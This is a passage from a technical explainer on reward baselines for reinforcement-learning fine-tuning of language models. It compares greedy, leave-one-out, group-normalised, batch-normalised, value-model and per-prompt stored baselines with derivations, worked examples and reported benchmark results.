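The excess-variance formula shows when extra samples would do better. Let μ be the expected reward, σ the standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt, and r_g the greedy reward. Leaving out the common factor E[‖S‖²], the excess variance is

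- (r_g − b*)² for the greedy baseline,
- (μ − b*)² + σ²/m for the average reward of m extra samples.

If the greedy reward is at least as close to b* as the expected reward is, no number of extra samples can beat it. Otherwise, there is a break-even number of samples. The table assumes σ = 1 and μ = b*, and its last column also assumes normally distributed rewards.

| Distance of the greedy reward from b* | Excess with greedy | Extra samples needed to beat it | Share of advantages with the same sign |
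|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 17 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 3 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 93% |

At a distance of 0.6, the greedy baseline is better than one extra sample (excess 1) or two (0.5) but worse than three (0.33). The earlier example with three responses almost exactly matches this case. Its greedy reward of 9 is 1.19 below b*, the standard deviation is 2, and the break-even point is 2.9 extra samples.

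The greedy baseline requires generating one extra response, so it should be compared with drawing one extra sample. If μ = b*, the greedy baseline is better when its reward is less than one standard deviation from the average. But the formula favors the greedy output because it counts the extra samples only as a baseline, and a program can also train on them. Ahmadian and colleagues gave this as their reason for preferring the leave-one-out baseline to ReMax's approach.

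### The two-armed bandit

Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of ReMax's gradient for responses of any length. This bound doesn't show that the greedy baseline helps, because the same argument gives plain REINFORCE a bound four times lower. If rewards lie between −M and M, subtracting the baseline can produce advantages as large as 2M.

To show an actual reduction, they turned to the simplest possible case, a "two-armed bandit" with only two responses. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of the better and the worse response, and p the probability of the better one. Version 4 of the paper assumes positive rewards and states that the greedy baseline has a lower variance than no baseline if

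p ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 r₁/(r₁ − r₂).

This condition always holds. With positive rewards, r₁ is larger than r₁ − r₂, so the fraction and the limit on p are both above 1. Yet according to the text that follows, the greedy baseline may increase the variance in the worst case.

The correct condition follows from the earlier result that, for positive b*, a baseline beats none only if it lies between 0 and 2b*. *VGAS* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models, derives the same interval for any choice from a finite vocabulary. With two responses, b* = (1−p)r₁ + p r₂, and there are two cases:

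- If the worse response is the greedy one, p is below 0.5 and 2b* is larger than r₁. The greedy reward r₂ is therefore inside the interval, and the baseline always helps.
- If the better response is the greedy one, the baseline helps only if r₁ < 2(1−p)r₁ + 2p r₂, which rearranges to p < r₁/(2(r₁ − r₂)).

The second limit can also be written as 0.5 + 0.5 r₂/(r₁ − r₂). The printed version differs from this in a single subscript, so it probably contains a typo.

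Take rewards of 1 and 0.1 and p = 0.9. The printed limit is 1.06, but the correct one is 0.56, so the greedy baseline should do harm here. It does. b* is 0.19, and the greedy reward is 1. With the log-odds as the only parameter, the variance is 0.003 without a baseline and 0.059 with the greedy one. (Li and colleagues use one parameter per response, which doubles both numbers.)

The December 2023 version of the paper stated more simply that the greedy baseline reduces the variance whenever p ≤ 0.5. That is false without the requirement that rewards be positive, which this version omitted. For example, with rewards of 1 and −0.1 and p = 0.3, the greedy reward is −0.1 while b* is 0.67, and the baseline raises the variance from 0.094 to 0.125.

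That version also conjectured that the result holds in general, but there is a counterexample with only three responses, even with positive rewards. Suppose the responses have probabilities 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08 and rewards 1, 1.1 and 0.1. The best response has a probability of only 0.02, but 2b* is about 0.74, so the greedy reward of 1 falls outside the interval. The probability of the best response doesn't determine whether the greedy reward falls inside the interval, because the policy may already give another good response most of the time.

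In version 4, Li and colleagues defend the worst case on three grounds. First, the variance stays bounded. Second, the expected reward has the same weakness, as Dayan had found for two actions; in the example with p = 0.9 it gives a variance of 0.047. Third, slower convergence late in training might be useful, since developers don't want to over-optimise the policy. The first two points are right, but the third seems doubtful. Noisier updates add random movement to the same expected update, which doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point. The KL penalty limits drift more directly.

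A better defence of the greedy baseline is that its comparison with "no baseline" depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero. In the example, b* happens to be 0.19, so a baseline of 0 is very close to it. Adding the same constant to both rewards makes the greedy baseline better than no baseline if the constant is greater than 0.62.

### Plain REINFORCE on OPT-1.3B

The arbitrary zero also matters for ReMax's main evidence that a baseline is necessary. In one batch of training with Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues saw rewards between −14.25 and 7.25. Without a baseline, the lowest-reward response contributes a gradient term about twice as large in magnitude as the highest-reward response does, ignoring differences in ‖S‖. The spread presumably reflects both differences between prompts, which the greedy baseline removes, and differences between responses to the same prompt, which it must preserve.

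The ReMax paper tested plain REINFORCE by training OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, on a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. REINFORCE didn't raise the reward effectively, but ReMax did in the same setting. The paper attributed the failure to the high variance of the gradients and didn't test plain REINFORCE on larger models.

This is good evidence against using raw scores, but weaker evidence for using the greedy output as the baseline. The evaluation rewards in the plot appear to lie between −9 and −3. If the training rewards were similar, nearly every update without a baseline lowered the probability of the sampled response, and subtracting one constant from all the rewards might have fixed much of that. Comparing the greedy baseline with no baseline can't separate the benefit of a different baseline for each prompt from the benefit of subtracting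 a constant. In the captioning experiments, plain REINFORCE worked reasonably well, scoring 3.4 CIDEr points below the greedy baseline.

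## Using the rewards of other sampled outputs

A program can sample several responses to each prompt, train on all of them, and use each one's reward in the baselines of the others, instead of generating a greedy output for the baseline. RLOO and GRPO both do this and differ mainly in what they do after subtracting the baseline.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Suppose the policy samples k responses to a prompt, with rewards R₁ to R_k. The baseline for response i is the average reward of the other k−1,

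bᵢ = (R₁ + … + R_k − Rᵢ) / (k−1),

and the update is the average of (Rᵢ − bᵢ)Sᵢ over the k responses.

The idea comes from *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives* (Mnih and Rezende, 2016), which trained models with hidden discrete variables, using the logarithm of an average over K samples as the objective. The plain gradient estimate multiplied every sample's gradient by the same number, so a good sample got no more credit than a bad one in the same set. Mnih and Rezende gave each sample its own signal by subtracting the value the objective would have if an average of the other K−1 samples replaced that sample. This took almost no extra computation, because the program had already computed all the values. It also adds no bias, because when the other samples are held fixed, any function of them is a constant baseline for the remaining one. The same argument works for plain rewards.

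In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used the rewards of the other samples as a baseline for ordinary REINFORCE. They trained a network to find short tours through 20 cities (the travelling salesman problem). They compared taking several samples per problem with taking a single sample and using a greedy baseline, among other options, and reported that taking several samples achieved the same performance with less data.

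They also tried sampling without replacement, so that no tour appears twice in a group, because a second copy of a response adds no information about the rewards. But samples drawn this way are not independent, so the average reward of the other samples is no longer a valid baseline. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) derives an unbiased estimator for this case, with a baseline that needs no additional model evaluations.

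Ahmadian and colleagues introduced the independent version to RLHF as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). Their rewards include the KL penalty, so the baseline does too. They describe the baseline as a parameter-free value function estimated at each training step. In their experiments, it did better than a moving average of past rewards.

The unbiasedness argument requires that the rewards of the other responses not depend on response i. A reward model that scores each response separately satisfies this condition, but a bonus for diversity within the group doesn't. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, a bonus that depends symmetrically on the pair is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the baseline is subtracted and the policy never learns from it.

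### Including the response's own reward

GRPO subtracts the group mean R̄, which includes the reward of the response being judged. The sum of all k rewards is Rᵢ + (k−1)bᵢ, so

Rᵢ − R̄ = Rᵢ − [Rᵢ + (k−1)bᵢ]/k = [(k−1)/k] (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

Turned round, the leave-one-out advantage is k/(k−1) times the reward minus the group mean. This holds for every response in every group, whatever the rewards are. Since the leave-one-out version is unbiased, the expected update with the group mean is

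E[(Rᵢ − R̄)Sᵢ] = [(k−1)/k] ∇J.

The response's own reward cancels the missing share 1/k of the gradient. A larger learning rate makes up for this shrinkage if all groups in a run are the same size. If sizes differ, the gradient is scaled by 0.75 for a prompt with 4 samples and by 0.94 for one with 16, which gives the second prompt slightly more weight.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the identity in an appendix to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, although the formula just above the proof includes a division by the standard deviation that the proof omits. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the factor (k−1)/k differently, for rewards of 0 and 1, by averaging over the number of correct answers in a group.

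### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in the response:

advantage = (Rᵢ − R̄)/s, where s² = Σ(Rⱼ − R̄)²/k.

The table works through a group of four responses, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.644.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
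|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Average of the other three | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 0.93 | −0.13 | 0.53 | −1.33 |
| Reward minus group mean | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Reward minus group mean, divided by s | 1.09 | −0.16 | 0.62 | −1.55 |

Within this group, the last three rows are multiples of one another, so they give the same gradient direction. (Software that uses k−1 instead of k in the formula for s multiplies the last row by 0.87, which doesn't change the direction either.) Suppose a second prompt has rewards of 0.57, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.40, so that all the differences are a tenth as large. Its leave-one-out advantages are also a tenth as large, but the last row of the table is the same. Dividing by s gives both prompts equal weight, even though the policy has ten times as much reward to gain on the first. It also enlarges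 any noise the reward model adds to such small differences.

For a large group, the sample standard deviation s is close to the true standard deviation σ of the rewards for that prompt, so the expected update is approximately ∇J/σ. Because σ varies between prompts, the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward over all prompts. Any real bias in GRPO's advantage therefore comes from dividing by s, not from subtracting the mean.

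If rewards are 0 or 1 and p is the probability of a correct answer, then σ = √(p(1−p)), and the new objective is 2 arcsin √p, whose gradient is ∇p/σ. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) therefore describes GRPO, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, as RLOO applied to this transformed success rate. The curve is steep near 0 and 1, so improvements on very hard and very easy prompts count for more. Going from 1% to 2% correct raises the objective about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

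*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact update for a finite group. When the centered rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation s, the update is s times the difference between the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor is s². Evenly split groups have the largest factor in both cases (0.5 and 0.25), but the division narrows the relative gap between them and uneven groups.

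With small groups, the division reweights prompts much less than the arcsine formula suggests. The table uses Bay and Yearick's exact sum to show how much extra weight a prompt gets relative to one with p = 0.5.

| Success probability p | Very large group | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 5.03 | 1.41 |

With eight samples, a hard prompt's extra weight never exceeds about 1.43, because dividing by s enlarges an update most when s takes its smallest nonzero value, which happens when only one of the eight answers is correct. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems with known solve rates, the division raises the share of the gradient on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. These figures appear to refer to the large-group objective, so the effect in an ordinary run should be smaller.

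### Graded rewards

When rewards take only two values, dividing by the group's standard deviation s changes the weight of a prompt but not the direction of its expected update. A reward model's scores take many values, so the division can change the direction as well. This happens because an extreme reward raises s and so reduces its own advantage. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *REINFORCE++* that, for normally distributed rewards, the expected normalised advantage isn't proportional to the true one. The division also limits how large an advantage can be. In a group of four the maximum is √3 ≈ 1.73, which the best response receives whether it beats three equal ones by 1 point or by 100.

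The effect is strongest with two samples. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* notes, the division then keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 9, 13 and 8. The true gradient is (−0.5, 0.9, −0.4). Using the group mean without the division gives half of that on average, (−0.25, 0.45, −0.2). With the division, the expected update is (−0.05, 0.21, −0.16). C's number now falls about three times as fast as A's, when it should fall more slowly. The policy is learning to beat another sample from itself as often as possible, by any margin.

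The arcsine formula also generally has no counterpart for graded rewards. The field ∇J/σ is the gradient of some objective only if σ is a function of J, at least locally. This holds for rewards of 0 and 1 but usually not for three or more reward values.

The division by σ also doesn't apply to GRPO's KL penalty, which is normally a separate term of the loss. In a large group, the combined update for a prompt is ∇J/σ − β∇KL, where J is the expected score from the reward model. This has the same direction as ∇J − βσ∇KL, so the effective strength of the penalty is βσ, and the policy can drift further on prompts where its responses have similar scores.

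### Whether the reweighting does harm

Liu and colleagues made the best-known criticism of GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, whose effect they call a "question-level difficulty bias". They object that GRPO normalises each question separately, whereas reinforcement learning programs usually normalise advantages over a whole batch. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also removes GRPO's division by response length, which, as with ReMax, favours long wrong answers.

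In a comparison of the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO stopped responses from growing wildly and made wrong answers substantially shorter. This is consistent with the length correction, but Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, and the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of that change. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) made a similar comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. After 80 steps, the version without either division reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy with two random seeds, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. The paper describes this gap as about the size of the difference between seeds.

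Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that dividing by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size. They show that the curvature of the expected reward (how quickly its slope changes) is bounded by a multiple of the reward variance. The division shortens steps when the variance is high, since a long step might overshoot, and allows longer ones when low variance makes them safe. They prove a better convergence bound for GRPO than for plain REINFORCE whenever the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. For a single prompt, a standard deviation below 0.4 corresponds to a success rate below 20% or above 80%.

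The proof rests on strong assumptions. Rewards are 0 or 1, each question has exactly one correct response, training uses exact gradients, and the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal. The last assumption rules out most of the critics' concerns. If prompts don't interfere, the policy can improve on each of them separately, and reweighting affects only the order in which it learns them. The weights affect the final policy when improving on one prompt worsens performance on another, or when a KL penalty discourages changes to the policy.

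Ge and colleagues' experiments give limited support for dividing by the standard deviation. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it did better than no normalisation or normalisation over the whole batch, mainly in the middle of training. With 7 billion parameters, they could not distinguish the three statistically. They also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, which picks each question with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. In the limit of large groups, this cancels the division on average, so the expected update again follows the average reward. The variant still did slightly better than the others with the larger model, which is some evidence that the useful part of the method doesn't depend on changing the objective.

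The clearest evidence that dividing by the standard deviation does harm comes from graded rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events and rewarded it with proper scoring rules, which a forecaster maximises on average by reporting the true probability. The runs differed only in whether they included the division. With it, the model became overconfident, and its forecasts got steadily worse on both scoring rules tested, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same.

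Dividing by the spread of scores in a group can push forecasts towards certainty. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, the sampled forecasts are all close to 0.8, and each is scored by its negative squared error (the Brier score). If the event happens, raising the forecast slightly improves the score at a rate of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If it doesn't, lowering the forecast improves the score at a rate of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The upward push occurs four times as often but is a quarter as strong, so the two balance. The spread of scores is also four times as large when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by it makes both pushes equally strong. The upward push still occurs four times as often, so the forecasts drift upwards.

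The same thing could happen with a learned reward model when rare, large differences in score are supposed to offset frequent, small ones. But *AlphaBet* used rewards from real outcomes and didn't test a learned reward model.

### Normalising over the whole batch

Hu and colleagues still divide by a standard deviation, but they use the same one for all prompts. Their basic algorithm, REINFORCE++, can work with a single response per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, then subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a large batch, one response barely affects the mean or the standard deviation, so the division is almost equivalent to changing the learning rate. It keeps the size of the advantages steady without favouring prompts whose rewards lie close together.

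The batch mean is a weak baseline, however, because it doesn't remove prompt offsets. With the earlier reward model, which scores cooking answers around 2 and tax answers around −5, nearly every cooking answer in an evenly split batch would get a positive advantage and nearly every tax answer a negative one. These offsets also inflate the batch's standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the differences the policy should learn from.

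A variant, REINFORCE++-Baseline, avoids this by subtracting each group's mean first and only then normalising over the batch. It differs from GRPO mainly in which standard deviation it uses, though Hu and colleagues also changed the formula for the KL penalty. GRPO scored higher in a chat test with a learned reward model (46.8 against 44.2), but the variant averaged higher on mathematics problems where the model could run code (24.10% against 22.58%).

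Hu and colleagues argue that baselines for individual prompts encourage overfitting. In one test, they trained a model on 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95.0% on those problems but solved almost none of the following year's, even with 16 attempts each. REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% on the training problems and, with 16 attempts, 40.0% on the new ones.

This gap is hard to attribute to the baseline. A valid baseline doesn't change the expected update, so it can cause overfitting only indirectly, for instance by making learning faster. The two methods also scale the advantages differently. In addition, GRPO had mastered its training problems within a few steps, while REINFORCE++ took 10 to 20. A fairer comparison would stop both runs at the same training accuracy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that REINFORCE++ doesn't clearly outperform GRPO when the test problems resemble the training problems.

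### Identical rewards and groups of two

If all k rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to s to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case. If rewards are 0 or 1 and each sample earns 1 with probability p, all k rewards are equal with probability p^k + (1−p)^k. For eight samples, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick report that 44% of groups on Big-Math have equal rewards. A reward model's scores rarely tie exactly unless the responses are identical, so in RLHF this mostly happens when the policy keeps producing the same text.

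These silent groups waste computation, but they don't bias the update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group mean is misleading if one looks only at the remaining groups. With p = 0.05 and k = 8, groups with at least one right and one wrong answer have an average success rate of about 15%, so the baseline is about three times the true rate. In these groups, a correct answer has an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95, and a wrong one −0.145 instead of −0.05. The paper states that the bias disappears when the silent groups are counted too. The figure for correct answers is 7/8 of 0.95 because the group mean includes the response's own reward, and the zeros from the silent groups bring the figure for wrong answers back to 7/8 of −0.05.

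Some algorithms, such as DAPO, discard groups in which every output received the same reward and sample more to fill the batch. If each replacement uses a newly drawn prompt, the relative weights of the prompts don't change and the update only becomes larger. An algorithm that kept resampling the same prompt until the rewards differed would give more weight to prompts whose rewards rarely differ. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the advantages according to each prompt's difficulty and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. Their method deliberately gives hard prompts more weight, so the gains may come from this weighting rather than from removing a bias.

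Groups of two almost never produce exact ties under a reward model, but their baseline is as noisy as it can be. It consists of one other reward, so its standard deviation equals that of the reward being judged. The two advantages are R₁ − R₂ and R₂ − R₁, and a mediocre response looks excellent next to a terrible one. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2021) notes that because the leave-one-out baseline is random, its variance can't fall below what the true expected reward would give. With μ as that expected reward, the variance of the whole group's update works out as

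(1/k) [V(μ) + (σ² E[‖S‖²] + ‖∇J‖²)/(k−1)].

V(μ)/k is the variance with the expected reward as the baseline, and the rest is the variance added by estimating that baseline. The ‖∇J‖² term arises because each response's reward is used in the other responses' baselines, which makes their updates correlated. In the earlier example with two responses and one parameter, two samples give a variance of 0.061, about 3.6 times the variance with the expected reward as the baseline and the same number of samples. The ratio falls to 1.9 with four samples and 1.4 with eight.

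## Running averages, value models and stored estimates

A program can estimate a baseline from rewards it has already seen, without sampling a second response during the update. The estimate can be a running average of all rewards, the output of a value model trained to predict rewards, or a stored number for each prompt. These estimates reflect earlier versions of the policy, so they can be out of date.

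### One running average for all prompts

The simplest estimate is the mean of all rewards so far. After S training steps it is

b = (1/S) Σ R(xₛ, yₛ),

where xₛ and yₛ are the prompt and response of step s. A close relative is the mean of the current batch, which Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, uses in his basic REINFORCE code.

The formula gives the same number for every prompt, so like the batch mean it doesn't remove the differences between prompts. With the earlier reward model, which scores cooking answers around 2 and tax answers around −5, the running average settles near −1.5 if half of the prompts are of each kind. The baseline then differs from the expected reward by 3.5 on every prompt, which adds about 12.25 E[‖S‖²] to the variance if b* is close to the expected reward. More data doesn't help, because estimating the overall mean more precisely doesn't reduce the gap between prompts.

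The average also lags behind the current reward during training. If the reward has risen steadily from 0 to 4, the mean of all past rewards is only 2. An exponential moving average, b ← b + η(R − b), gives older rewards less weight and lags by roughly the rise per step divided by η. With a rise of 0.01 per step and η = 0.05, the lag is about 0.2.

### PPO's value model

PPO's value model gives a separate baseline for every prompt and every position in the response. It is a second copy of the language model that outputs one number per position instead of token probabilities. Its prediction V(sₜ), where sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before position t, estimates the total reward still to come. Lambert notes that this is normally the reward after subtracting the KL penalties.

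Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy generates a batch of responses, and the program stores the value model's prediction at every position.
2. The program computes the reward for each token, including the KL penalty.
3. From the rewards and the stored predictions, it computes an advantage for each position. The advantage plus the stored prediction becomes the value model's new target.
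4. It updates the policy with the advantages, and the value model by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the targets, which it treats as constants.

A target based on one sampled response is noisy, but the expected reward is still the prediction with the smallest average squared error. A well-trained value model therefore approximates the expected reward, not b*.

Developers often start the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or from the instruction-tuned model with a new output layer. According to Lambert, many also train it alone before using it to update the policy.

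When the value model is used only as a baseline, the advantage of token t is the sum of the rewards from t onwards minus V(sₜ). V(sₜ) depends on the earlier tokens but not on the token chosen at t, so subtracting it adds no bias, and a bad value model only makes the updates noisier.

### Mixing predictions with the observed reward

PPO usually computes the advantage differently, with a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the change in the prediction at each token,

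δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward for token t and V is 0 after the last token. The advantage adds up the current change and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

advantage = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The original formula also has a discount factor, which RLHF normally sets to 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed rewards minus V(sₜ), so the value model serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0, only δₜ remains.

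Suppose the only reward is R at the end of the response, and n tokens remain, counting token t. Collecting terms gives

advantage = λⁿ⁻¹R + (1−λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻²V(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁)] − V(sₜ).

Only the last term is a baseline. The predictions in the bracket come after token t, so they depend on it. They replace part of the observed reward, which reduces variance because a prediction doesn't vary with how the remaining tokens are sampled. However, if their errors depend on which token is chosen at t, they bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues show that the value model adds bias only if it is inaccurate and λ is below 1.

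For example, suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B with equal probability, and the final reward averages 1 after A and 0 after B. The value model correctly predicts 0.5 at the start, but predicts 0.4 after A and 0.6 after B.

| λ | Average advantage of A | Average advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

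At λ = 0, training makes the worse token more likely. An error in the starting prediction of 0.5 would not have this effect, because it would shift both advantages equally.

The effect of setting λ to 0.95 grows with the length of the response. For a token 100 positions before the end, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the value model's predictions make up the rest. With λ = 0.99, the reward's weight is 37% at that distance and 0.004% at 1,000 tokens.

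Even a constant error in the value model's predictions can cause bias, because the token that ends the response has no later prediction to offset it. If every prediction is 1 too low and λ = 0, the errors cancel for ordinary tokens, but the end-of-text token gets an advantage that is 1 too high, so the policy learns to stop early.

### The experiment on Llama-7B

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether the reduction in variance is worth this bias in RLHF. They trained models based on Llama-7B with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogues, using λ values of 1.0, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased. Their explanation is that a language model that can already follow instructions concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the variance is low from the start and reducing it gains little.

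The best run (λ = 1) still subtracted V(sₜ), so the experiment is evidence against replacing observed rewards with predictions, not against using value models as baselines. It measured only the proxy reward. For the final models, GPT-4 compared the responses with reference answers, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Method | TL;DR summaries | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
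|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Value model as a pure baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |

The single running average did at least as well as the value model, even though it doesn't adjust for differences between prompts. This may be because the value model's predictions were poor. Unlike the running-average version, the value-model version also leaves out KL penalties from before the current token when assigning credit.

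On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 when the value model was used only as a baseline. Value predictions that are too low could produce such short responses, though Ahmadian and colleagues didn't test this.

### Repairing the value model

Later work found this kind of failure in longer responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

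They traced the collapse to two causes. First, the value model was initialized from a reward model, which had only learned to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value model's predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, each δₜ is too high, and the errors add up to large positive advantages for early tokens. Second, the value model's targets were computed with λ = 0.95, so the final reward has little effect on the targets for early tokens, which come mostly from the value model's own predictions.

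VC-PPO, a repaired version of PPO, first trains the value model on responses from a frozen policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems was 5.6% for PPO, 35.8% for GRPO and 41.9% for VC-PPO.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ and got the opposite of Ahmadian and colleagues' result:

| Policy's λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
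|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

The pretrained value model may explain the difference, because better predictions make a low λ less harmful. Longer responses also have more variance to remove. Yuan and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias at any λ, because their derivation removes only V(sₜ) and leaves the later predictions in the update.

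*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added seven techniques to PPO and reported better AIME results than GRPO and DAPO. One of these techniques adjusts λ to the length of the response (*Reinforced MLLM*, 2025). With so many changes at once, the overall result doesn't show how much the value model contributed.

*Start Classifying* (2026) trains value models by classification, and λ = 1 again worked best for the policy, even though the task was mathematics and the value model was pretrained. The method divides the range of possible values into 101 bins. The value model predicts a probability for each bin and is trained against a smoothed target distribution, but PPO uses only the mean of the predicted distribution as V(sₜ). With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 18.7% accuracy on five competitions, compared with 15.9% for PPO with an ordinary value model and 16.0% for DAPO.

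The paper attributes part of this gain to more accurate predictions on responses that are likely to fail. If the true chance of success is 0.1 but the value model predicts 0.4, a success gets an advantage of 0.6 instead of 0.9, and a failure gets −0.4 instead of −0.1. At λ = 1, these errors cancel in the expected gradient, so better predictions should help mainly by reducing variance.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary value models have a more basic limit. These models output a prediction in a single pass, so they can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, and theorists have constructed tasks whose value functions probably need more. This is a worst-case argument, but their measurements fit it. They trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, ten times at each size. The larger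 models were hardly more accurate, and the results varied sharply between random seeds. A λ below 1 relies on comparing possible next segments of a solution, but when given two, an ordinary value model picked the better one only 60% of the time.

Their alternative, GenAC, writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. Even GPT-5 predicted poorly without training on the policy's results. GenAC picked the better of two segments 71% of the time, and the policy trained with it reached an average accuracy of 51.9% on six mathematics tests. VC-PPO, which uses a conventional value model, reached 50.4%, barely more than GRPO (50.2%) and RLOO (49.9%), which compare samples instead. GenAC needs about twice as much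 computation per step as PPO.

These repairs all used rewards for correct answers. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) instead trains a value model on preference data in advance and uses its estimates to guide the policy, with no further rewards during policy training. The value model is no longer just a baseline, so its errors can bias the update directly.

### One stored number per prompt

Xu and Ding's Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) replaces the value network with a table that holds one estimate per prompt. It samples one response each time it uses a prompt. Rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the estimate v is a success rate. The table stores v as two running counts, α for successes and β for failures, with v = α/(α+β).

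1. Before training, the program samples eight responses to each prompt and sets the counts to match their success rate, with a total of 8.
2. It draws a batch of prompts, each with a probability proportional to √(v(1−v)) + 0.05. A prompt with an estimate of 0.5 is eleven times as likely to come up as one with an estimate of 0 or 1.
3. It samples one response per prompt and computes the advantage r − v, using the estimate from before this response.
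4. It multiplies both counts by a factor ρ and adds 1 to α after a success or to β after a failure. The more the policy has changed since it last answered the prompt, measured by KL divergence, the smaller ρ is, but it always stays between 0.875 and 0.96.
5. It subtracts the batch mean from the advantages, divides them by the batch's standard deviation and updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss, which limits how far the policy can move on one batch.

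Suppose both counts are 4, ρ is 0.875 and the response is correct. The advantage before normalisation is 0.5. The counts become 4.5 and 3.5, and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.5625. In general, the estimate moves by (r − v)/(ρ(α+β) + 1), so it is an exponential moving average with an adjustable rate. Xu and Ding note that this form also works for graded rewards, but they didn't test it with a learned reward model.

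Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code, was trained with SPO and with GRPO and tested on five mathematics competitions. Taking the most common of 32 answers gave an average accuracy of 63.8% for SPO and 60.4% for GRPO. Individual answers were nearly equal in average accuracy, at 56.0% and 55.7%. SPO's baseline removed almost half of the variance of the raw rewards, and accuracy dropped sharply in a run without it. Starting without the eight initial samples made training unstable at first and lowered the final accuracy.

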